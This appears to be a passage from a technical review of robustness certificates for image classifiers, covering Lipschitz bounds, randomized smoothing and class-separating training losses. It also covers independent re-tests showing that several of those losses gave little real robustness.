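In the grey-value classifier from the first section, the gap changes by $2as$ per unit of grey, where $s$ is the steepness and $a$ the last-layer weight. Dividing the gap by this rate gives 4/200, 0.04/2 and 0.8/2 for the three rows of the table, which are exactly the input margins of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.40. The match is exact because the classifier is linear. In a nonlinear network, the gap usually shrinks more slowly than the worst case allows, so the true input margin is larger than the guaranteed radius. An image without a certificate may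 therefore still be robust.

With more than two classes, each competing class has its own gap and its own $K$, and the smallest ratio of gap to $K$ sets the guaranteed radius. The runner-up does not always have the smallest ratio. If "dog" trails "cat" by 2 with $K = 4$, and "truck" trails "cat" by 5 with $K = 20$, the guaranteed distances are 0.5 for "dog" and 0.25 for "truck". The radius is therefore 0.25, set by "truck" even though its logit is much lower than the logit for "dog".

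A coarser version needs only one constant for the whole network. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, assumed that the full list of logits moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$ in the l2 norm. Suppose the cat logit falls by $a$ and the dog logit rises by $b$. Then $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$, and the gap shrinks by $a + b$. That sum is largest when $a$ and $b$ are equal, at $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$ each, which makes it $\sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|$. With $M$ for the logit margin, the prediction is therefore safe against every perturbation with

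$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 4 and $L = 8$, the radius is 0.35. The constant $K$ for a single pair of classes is at most $\sqrt{2}L$ and can be much smaller, so bounding each pair separately certifies a radius at least as large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a version that separates the last layer from the rest. The difference between two logits is $(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant, so $K$ is at most $\|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}\|$ times the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor $h$. Training losses that push classes apart in feature space don't limit the Lipschitz constant of $h$, so they don't by themselves guarantee that a perturbation cannot change the answer.

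### Sensitivity near one image

A single $K$ for all possible inputs can be needlessly pessimistic. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pointed out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat around real images and changes steeply only between the classes. The steep zones determine the global constant even if no photograph lies in them. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore bounded the slope only within a distance $R$ of the image. For predicted class $c$, the guaranteed radius is

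$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{ R,\;\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla z_c(x') - \nabla z_j(x')\|_q} \right\}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The proof adds up the changes in the gap along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. By Hölder's inequality, each change is at most the length of the step times the size of the gradient. If the step is measured in the l2 norm, so is the gradient. For an l-infinity budget, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these.

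The guaranteed radius can't exceed $R$, because the slope may be steeper beyond that distance. Suppose again that the gap is 4 and the steepest slope anywhere is 8, but that within a distance of 1 from this image the slope never exceeds 3. The ratio 4/3 is larger than 1, so the guaranteed radius is 1, twice the 0.5 that the global constant gives.

Hein and Andriushchenko found in their experiments that the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They derived the bound for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers because almost every path through the network has to be treated separately. Most later work on deep networks returned to global constants and tried to make them small.

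### Bounding a deep network

A deep network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper limit on $L$. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated it by applying the layer repeatedly to a random vector, which turns the vector towards the direction the layer stretches most. During training, this takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

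The product can be far too large, because one layer may shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave both features unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. For a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Half of the test images had a guaranteed l2 radius of at most 0.012, about the same as changing nine colour values by one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

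Training can shrink this discrepancy. Lipschitz-margin training computes $L$ at each step and adds $\sqrt{2}cL$ to every logit except the true class's before calculating the loss, where $c$ is the radius the designer wants. For the cat image with $L = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the dog logit rises from 3 to 3.71 and "cat" still has the highest logit. With $L = 8$, the dog logit rises to 8.66, and the loss counts the image as misclassified. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't help because the added term also grows tenfold, so the network has to widen the gap between the logits relative to its sensitivity.

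On the small network, this training lowered the computed bound to 1.4 times the steepest slope found and raised the median guaranteed radius to 1.02. This was slightly larger than 0.97, the median size of the perturbations with which an attack fooled the ordinary network. Large guarantees were harder to obtain for larger networks. On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network trained this way had a median guaranteed radius of only about 0.03. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% after training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Under an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 21% for the network trained with weight decay. The attack ran for 100 steps without restarts, so a better one might have found more errors. Changing the design and raising $c$ increased the median guaranteed radius to above 0.08 but lowered clean accuracy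 to 86%.

### Maximising the guaranteed radius

Cross-entropy rewards a wide logit gap and is indifferent to how steeply the gap changes. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, added a second term to the loss that penalises a small guaranteed radius. They computed the radius pair by pair,

$$\underline{R}(x, y) = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}{L_{yi}}$$

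where $L_{yi}$ is an upper limit on the sensitivity of the gap between classes $y$ and $i$. The penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly. In place of the minimum, training uses a smooth approximation that takes account of all the rivals and never exceeds the true minimum. The logit gap needed for a given radius moves with $L_{yi}$ as training proceeds, which is what makes the margin "dynamic".

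A loose $L_{yi}$ would make the penalty suppress the network more than necessary, so Fazlyab and colleagues also tightened the bound. Their method exploits the fact that the common activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a slope between 0 and 1. One can write it as a straight line of slope 1/2 plus a remainder whose slope lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The straight part merges exactly with the weights on either side, and only the remainder needs a worst-case bound. For a layer $W$, a ReLU and a layer $G$, the limit falls from $\|G\|\|W\|$ to

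$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|GW\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|G\|\|W\|$$

In the example with the two opposite layers, the tighter bound gives 50.5 instead of 100. The reduction accumulates over many layers. In the CIFAR-10 network of Fazlyab and colleagues, the average limit on a gap's sensitivity was 139.75 with the plain product and the factor $\sqrt{2}$, 23.43 with the tighter bound, and 11.26 when that bound was applied directly to each pair of classes. Making the constant twelve times smaller makes the guaranteed radius twelve times larger, without any change to the network.

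The experiments on CIFAR-10 used an l2 budget of 36/255. A network with ordinary training had 87.5% clean accuracy, 32.5% accuracy under PGD and 0% certified accuracy. The same design trained with the new loss had 74.8% clean accuracy, 72.3% accuracy under PGD and 64.2% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between 64.2% and 72.3%. The best earlier method of comparable size in the paper's table reached 60.7% certified accuracy.

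The advantage did not carry over to Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their result there as on par with the best methods, but they report 18.0% certified accuracy, against 23.4% for an earlier method, and 24.0% clean accuracy, against 35.9% for ordinary training. They list the computation needed for pairwise bounds, which grows with the number of classes, as a limitation of the method.

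### Networks that cannot stretch their input

Another approach is to build every layer so that it cannot increase distances. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1, and this bound is not loose because no layer stretches a direction that another shrinks. If the whole network has $L = 1$, the guaranteed radius is the logit margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The network cannot widen its logit margin just by scaling up the logits, since that would break the bound, so a wider logit margin guarantees a wider input margin. A budget of 36/255 requires a logit margin of only 0.20, which with two classes corresponds to a softmax confidence of 0.55.

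In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design up to two billion weights. They proved that a filter sliding over a single-channel image preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their layers therefore shift some features by one position and mix them with orthogonal matrices. Between layers, they take the absolute value of some features, which can bring two inputs closer together but never farther apart.

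An ordinary training step would make the matrices no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues multiply each one by a small rotation instead. They approximate the rotation with the first few terms of a power series. This leaves small errors, so once per pass through the training data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The table gives their best results, in percent. These results are higher than those of nearly all the earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks in their comparison. All radii are in the l2 norm.

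| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

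Part of the progress on CIFAR-10 comes from extra training images made by a generative model, which both CIFAR rows use. At 36/255, such images raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, an earlier orthogonal design, from 70.6% to 78.3%. With the same images, a LipNeXt network almost four times the size of BRONet reached 79.2%. Without them, an older network still leads at 108/255, with 49.0% certified accuracy against LipNeXt's 45.9%, though the older network's clean accuracy is ten points lower.

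On ImageNet, the larger networks made more of a difference. At a radius of 1, the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy and 18.8% clean accuracy. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) constructed networks whose certificates are correct in exact arithmetic but false when the networks run on ordinary hardware. Someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. Such weights are unlikely to arise by accident, but a buyer cannot simply trust the certificates supplied with a network. To fix this, Murray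 separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the budget and allows for that error in the certificate.

### A certificate from noise

Lipschitz-bounded networks restrict the design of every layer. Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and averages its answers over noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within an l2 radius of

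$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof is easiest to picture with two classes. Perturbing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Suppose we know only that the network labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst network consistent with this fact has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or a distance of 0.32. A shift of 0.32 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and splits the labels evenly, while a shorter shift leaves "cat" in the majority. Every other network consistent with the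 90% figure does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them. Because the worst network is possible, no larger radius can follow from the two class probabilities alone.

This is the gap-to-sensitivity inequality in another form. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's probability under noise changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the image. The noise imposes this limit, however large or irregular the network is. Two such scores can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit. For $\sigma = 0.25$ that gives $K = 8$, and a gap of 2.56 divided by 8 is again 0.32.

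The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are shares of noisy copies, not softmax confidences. Each copy counts once, whether the network labels it with a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99, so changing the temperature does not affect these shares. A network could be 99% confident on the clean image and still label only 55% of the noisy copies "cat", which at $\sigma = 0.25$ certifies a radius of only 0.03. Another might never exceed a confidence of 0.6 but label almost every copy correctly, which certifies a large radius. The certificate covers only the label, so guarantees about calibration under attack need a separate argument.

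Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used a cautious lower estimate from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and took $p_B$ to be at most $1 - p_A$. For each image, the chance of issuing a wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius to $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$, because the lower estimate of $p_A$ is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

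### What the guarantees cost

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noisy images and measured the following accuracies, in percent, on 500 test images, using the best noise level for each radius.

| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
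| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

At a radius of 1, this 2019 result is well above that of the two-billion-weight LipNeXt, which has 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy. The test sets differ and the smoothing figures hold only with high probability, but neither is likely to explain a gap of nearly 15 points. Smoothing benefits from using an unrestricted network.

Randomized smoothing needs a lot of computation to certify an image. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card, so the full test set needs about 42 hours. One ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but with so few copies the classifier declined to answer on 12% of ImageNet images. An attacker can make it decline more often by pushing the two leading labels towards an even split.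 A Lipschitz-bounded network can certify an image with one ordinary run and a division, because its Lipschitz constant is the same for every image. Most of its computation goes into training, where the largest LipNeXt took about 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors.

Later smoothing methods often put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million on ImageNet, and draws 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. It aims to avoid a single global noise level, which cannot suit small and large radii equally well. Training the classifier better also helps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that an adversarial training objective raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points at a radius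 of 0.75 and 3.8 points at 1.00.

### Why a small l2 certificate says little about 8/255

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74 (443/255), more than ten times the radius of a certificate at 36/255. An l2 budget of 36/255, spread evenly over the image, allows each value to change by 0.65 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, which is less than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. Even 108/255 allows only about two steps. The l2 certificate also covers some changes that the l-infinity budget forbids, such as moving a single colour value by 36 steps. LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 and the leaderboard's 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, and the higher figure is not evidence that LipNeXt is more robust.

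Smoothing could in principle reach an l2 radius of 1.74, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ the network would have to label at least 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. At $\sigma = 1$, 96% would be enough, but the noise then has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white, which obscures most of a 32-pixel photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) likewise attributes the small l-infinity radii of smoothing to theoretical limits. The conversion is more practical for smaller budgets, because 2/255 in every value needs an l2 radius of 0.43. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits earlier work with the best certified l-infinity robustness with this approach.

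Other methods certify the l-infinity budget directly. Interval bound propagation replaces each colour value with the range an attacker can reach, such as 112 to 128, and computes the range of every later number in the network. The image is safe if the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest score for each rival. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so designers train the network to keep them narrow, which reduces clean accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared such methods over many settings. It found that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original method is still among the best when clean accuracy is the priority, but newer variants do better when the priority is certified accuracy.

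Certificates that compare the margin with the network's sensitivity remain competitive at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 if the network's Lipschitz constant limits how much l-infinity changes can affect its output. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) excludes CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from its comparison of certified training for ReLU networks, on the grounds that Lipschitz-based methods clearly perform best there.

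## Does pushing classes apart in feature space make a classifier robust?

The last layer of a network receives only the feature vector, so an attacker who wants a cat image labelled "dog" has to move the image's features across that layer's decision boundary. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this is easy mainly because the features of different classes lie close together. They and several other groups designed training losses that push the classes apart. These losses add little computation compared with adversarial training and leave clean accuracy at around 90% on CIFAR-10. In independent tests, however, networks trained with them but without adversarial training had almost no robustness.

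### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues give each class $k$ a prototype $w_k$, a point in feature space that the network learns along with its weights. For an image with features $f$ and true class $y$, out of $K$ classes, the prototype conformity loss is

$$L_{PC} = \|f - w_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\Big(\|f - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\|\Big)$$

The first distance pulls the image's features towards the prototype of its own class. The distances $\|f - w_j\|$ have a minus sign, so training increases them and pushes the features away from the other prototypes. The distances $\|w_y - w_j\|$ don't involve the image and push the prototypes apart.

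Suppose there are three classes and each image's feature is a single number. The dog prototype is at −7, the cat prototype at 0 and the truck prototype at 7. A cat image at −1 is 1 from its own prototype, 6 from the dog's and 8 from the truck's. The cat prototype is 7 from each of the others, so the loss is 1 − ½[(6 + 7) + (8 + 7)] = −13. Moving the image's feature to 0 would lower the loss to −14.

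Doubling every number in this example also lowers the loss, from −13 to −26. Each image keeps the same nearest prototype, so no prediction changes and no image becomes harder to attack. The formula therefore rewards stretching the whole feature space, which improves robustness no more than multiplying all the logits by ten does.

Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to the usual cross-entropy and apply both at several depths. In their 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, side branches at two intermediate depths compress the features into shorter lists, and the loss acts on those lists as well as on the features near the output. The network trains for 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 with the combined loss. In their tests, adding the loss at intermediate depths improved robustness. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 0.01% after ordinary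 training, 13.6% with the loss near the output only, 20.7% with one intermediate depth added and 27.2% with both. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 90.5% compared with 90.8%. Applying the loss only at the earliest layer gave no robustness and reduced clean accuracy to 74.3%.

Mustafa and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let $\lambda$ be the farthest that any permitted perturbation can move an image's features. If the closest features of two different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, the regions an attacker can reach from each class do not overlap, and they conclude that no permitted perturbation can succeed.

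The loss controls only one side of the condition, the separation between classes. Stretching the features widens this separation but increases $\lambda$ in the same proportion, so a condition that failed before still fails. Without adversarial training, the loss contains no perturbed images, so nothing in it keeps $\lambda$ small.

The guarantee also requires the classifier's boundary to run through the gap between the regions. If two images have features at 0 and 10 and $\lambda$ is 4, the first region ends at 4 and the second begins at 6. A classifier whose boundary lies at 3 labels both images correctly, but an attacker can push the first one across. All the conditions for the guarantee must hold for new images as well as for the training set.

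Croce and Hein tested a published 110-layer network of this kind with AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 89.16% and its robust accuracy was 0.28%. They list the published robust accuracy as 32.32%, while the tables of Mustafa and colleagues give 27.2% without adversarial training and 46.7% with it. The network lost nearly all its claimed robustness, whichever of these figures is used.

The original evaluation had looked careful. Mustafa and colleagues found that many small steps reduced accuracy more than one large step, that attacks computed on the network itself reduced it more than attacks computed on another network, and that accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew. All three results are expected of a network that does not mask its gradients. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the combined loss, including the prototypes, and accuracy fell only from 27.2% to 27.1%.

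The attack was too weak. Its ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, can move a colour value by at most $\epsilon$ in total, so a value that starts at the lower edge of the permitted range can return to its original level but never reach the upper edge. Auto-PGD uses the same cross-entropy loss with 100 steps and a much larger initial step, and it reduced accuracy to 8.16% by itself. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced it only to 33.91%. The gradient was therefore useful, and most of the apparent robustness came from stopping the search early.

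### Fixed centres at equal distances

In the prototype conformity loss, the prototypes move during training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed them in advance. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss assigns each class $k$ an unchangeable centre $\mu_k$ and penalises only the squared distance between an image's features and the right centre:

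$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_y\|^2$$

A trained network assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest in feature space. All centres lie at the same distance $C$ from the origin, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Pang and colleagues set $C$ to 10.

The best arrangement for ten classes follows from a short calculation. Add up the ten centres and take the squared length of the sum. It equals the ten squared lengths, which are 100 each, plus the inner products of all 90 ordered pairs of different centres. A squared length cannot be negative, so the 90 inner products add up to at least −1,000 and average at least −1,000/90, or about −11.1. The largest of them cannot be below the average. The best possible arrangement therefore makes all of them equal to −11.1, which happens when the centres are equally spaced and their sum is zero. In general,

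$$\mu_i \cdot \mu_j = -\frac{C^2}{K-1}, \qquad \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 = \frac{2K}{K-1}\,C^2$$

For ten classes and $C = 10$, the angle between any two centres is 96.4 degrees and their distance is 14.9. The boundary between two classes lies halfway between their centres, 7.45 from each. With only two classes, the centres would be 20 apart, and with three they would form a triangle with sides of 17.3. With a hundred classes, the distance is 14.2, barely more than the 14.1 between centres at right angles. Arranging $K$ classes this way requires at least $K - 1$ feature dimensions, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough.

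Pang and colleagues justify the loss with an argument about the density of training images. Earlier theoretical work showed that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one. Collecting more photographs is expensive, so they proposed packing the features of the existing ones more tightly, hoping to give the network enough neighbours of the same class around each image to learn from. In their analysis, cross-entropy tends to spread features out, because it depends only on differences between logits and a network can often lower it by moving features farther out, where they are sparse. The centre loss is lowest when every image's features sit exactly on the centre for its class. In a ten-dimensional feature space, halving all distances to the centre squeezes the same images into about a thousandth of the volume.

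The weak step in this argument is the one from features to images. Robust learning needs more examples because the classifier must be correct in regions of image space that contain no training images. Squeezing the features of 5,000 cat photographs into a small ball adds no new photographs and doesn't determine where the features of a slightly altered photograph will land.

### Testing the centre loss

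With a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues reported 92.7% clean accuracy and 24.8% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255. The same network trained with cross-entropy had 3.6% accuracy under attack. Class centres drawn at random on the sphere gave 18.4%, which suggested that most of the gain came from tight clusters and the rest from equal spacing. A 110-layer network reached 31.4%.

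Croce and Hein tested two of these networks, one trained with the centre loss alone and one with both the centre loss and adversarial training. The table gives accuracies in percent at 8/255.

| Test | Centre loss alone | Centre loss with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52 | 80.89 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48 | 57.07 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00 | 43.50 |
| FAB | 0.00 | 44.06 |
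| Square | 35.82 | 49.73 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 43.48 |
| Published robust accuracy | 31.4 | 55.0 |

The first network appears almost unbreakable under a cross-entropy attack but has no robustness under two other attacks. The cross-entropy attack is weak because the centres are so far apart. If the logits are the negative squared distances to the centres, an image exactly on its own centre has one logit of 0 and nine of −222. Gaps this wide saturate the cross-entropy, so its gradient disappears. Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the logits of such a network, with the largest near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, so saturation was only part of the problem.

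They then dropped softmax and made the attack minimise the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

The two groups disagree about which attacks the original evaluation used. Tramèr and colleagues write that it used standard attacks, such as PGD on cross-entropy, and included no analysis of adaptive ones. But Pang and colleagues state that they adapted their attacks, and their paper gives the formulas. The untargeted version maximised the distance from the correct centre, and the targeted version minimised the distance to a chosen wrong centre. Tramèr and colleagues later succeeded with essentially the same loss as the targeted version. Their account of the original evaluation is hard to reconcile with the published text, but their result on the defence's robustness agrees with AutoAttack's.

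The untargeted version can favour moves that don't change the classifier's answer. Suppose an attack moves a cat's features 10 units straight outwards from the origin. They are now 10 from the cat centre and 23.3 from every other centre, so the answer is still "cat". Moving them 7.5 units towards the dog centre instead would change the answer, but they would then be only 7.5 from the cat centre. Maximising distance from the cat centre therefore favours the first move. The targeted version doesn't have this flaw, but its single target may be hard to reach from a particular image. Trying every wrong class probably accounts for much of what Tramèr and colleagues gained.

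Pang and colleagues also tested for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly altered images. Accuracy fell from 57% with 128 random samples per step to 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192, close to the 36% under a ten-step PGD attack. They took this agreement as a sign that the robustness was real. However, both attacks optimised the same adapted losses, so their agreement suggests that the gradient of those losses was accurate but is little evidence of whether a better choice of loss or target would succeed.

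The adversarially trained network kept 43.48% robust accuracy, about the same as the 44.04% of the larger baseline network of Mądry and colleagues. Pang and colleagues note a property of the centre loss that helps to explain this. Write $f$ for the features of the clean image and $f'$ for those of its perturbed copy. If training includes both, the loss contains two squared distances to the same centre, and

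$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f - f'\|^2 \le \|f - \mu_y\|^2 + \|f' - \mu_y\|^2$$

The right-hand side can be small only if the perturbation moves the features very little. Adversarial training therefore limits this movement, which the centre loss does not do when it is used on clean images alone.

### Binary codes and repulsive prototypes

In 2019, Verma and Swami instead used error-correcting output codes to separate the classes. As Tramèr and colleagues describe the method, each class receives a codeword of zeros and ones, and a separate classifier learns to predict each bit. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the combined predictions. Four bits are enough to give ten classes distinct codewords, but a longer code can correct some wrong predictions. If the codewords have 16 bits and any two differ in at least eight places, the nearest codeword is still the right one after any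 three bits have flipped.

Engineers use error-correcting codes to protect messages against noise, which seldom flips many bits at once. Verma and Swami hoped that classifiers trained on different tasks would also not all fail together. But an attacker who knows the whole ensemble can use the gradients of all its members to look for one perturbation that flips many bits.

In the published results, the ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, where no classifier can exceed 10%. Verma and Swami noted that accuracy fell as the budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the results as evidence of gradient masking and found a likely cause in the code. The ensemble mapped each prediction to a value between 0 and 1, took its logarithm and applied softmax. The cross-entropy attack then took another logarithm, and rounding errors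 in these steps could ruin the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and attacked the logit margin instead. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 57% Verma and Swami had reported. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way.

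A later code-based defence, *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than the ensemble of Verma and Swami. This is weak evidence of robustness, because that ensemble keeps less than 5% accuracy under a proper attack. Research on the idea continues, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes instead of fixing them by hand.

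In *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2021) returned to giving each class a fixed point, or prototype, in an output space. Before training, they used gradient descent to push the prototypes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 apart in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained a small 18-layer ResNet, on clean images only, to map each image close to its class's prototype. They knew that the centre loss had failed and wrote that distance between class centres is not enough for robustness, but they expected a larger separation to help.

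Their network had 92.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.7% and 20.5%. If 51.3% were the true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small network trained without perturbed images would beat the adversarially trained baseline by seven points and also have higher clean accuracy.

There are reasons to doubt this robustness, which was tested with PGD and with perturbations made on another network. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 48.4%, so the shorter attack had not converged. The network also kept more than 60% of its robustness when the perturbation budget doubled, a milder decline than for an adversarially trained network. Such a slow decline can also mean that the attack is failing, although Serban and colleagues count it as a strength. Attacks on the network itself did more damage than transferred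 perturbations, which they argue shows that gradients are not masked. But the prototype conformity network passed the same check before AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.28%. Without tests using targeted losses and a gradient-free attack, 51.3% can be treated only as a loose upper limit on robust accuracy.

### What the losses leave out

A small example shows how a loss on clean features can be perfect while the classifier remains fragile. Let an image again be a single grey value, with one dark image at 0.1 and one light image at 0.9. The centre loss places the two class centres at −10 and 10. Consider two networks that each compute one feature:

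- The first rises steadily, with $h = 25(x - 0.5)$.
- The second stays at −10 up to a grey value of 0.11, climbs to 10 by 0.13 and stays there.

Both networks map the dark image to exactly −10 and the light image to exactly 10, so they have the same feature separation of 20, the same centre loss of zero and the same prototype conformity loss. But the first network changes its answer at an input of 0.5 and the second at 0.12. The dark image therefore has an input margin of 0.40 in the first network and 0.02 in the second, where a permitted change of 8/255 is enough to get it misclassified.

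To get a robustness guarantee from a margin in feature space, we have to divide it by the sensitivity of the features to the pixels. For the centres at $C = 10$, an image exactly on its centre is 7.45 from the nearest boundary. A perturbation within 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74, so to guarantee that no such perturbation changes the predicted class, the features would have to move by no more than 7.45/1.74, or about 4.3, per unit of change in the image.

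A loss computed on clean images trains a network to map each training image to the right part of feature space, but between those images the features can change as steeply as the network's weights allow. The re-tests indicate that they do change steeply in trained networks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, AutoAttack changed the predicted class of every image that the centre-loss network had classified correctly.

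### Ordinary training already separates the classes

Ordinary training tends to produce nearly the same geometry by itself, so if separated features made a classifier robust, ordinarily trained classifiers should already be robust. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) continued training networks after they classified every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards their average, a process they named neural collapse. The class averages move towards equal lengths and equal angles, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes, and the weights of the last layer come to match them. For ten classes, the angle between averages, measured from their common centre, again approaches 96.4 degrees. Training with cross-entropy therefore slowly leads to the arrangement that Pang and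 colleagues set by hand.

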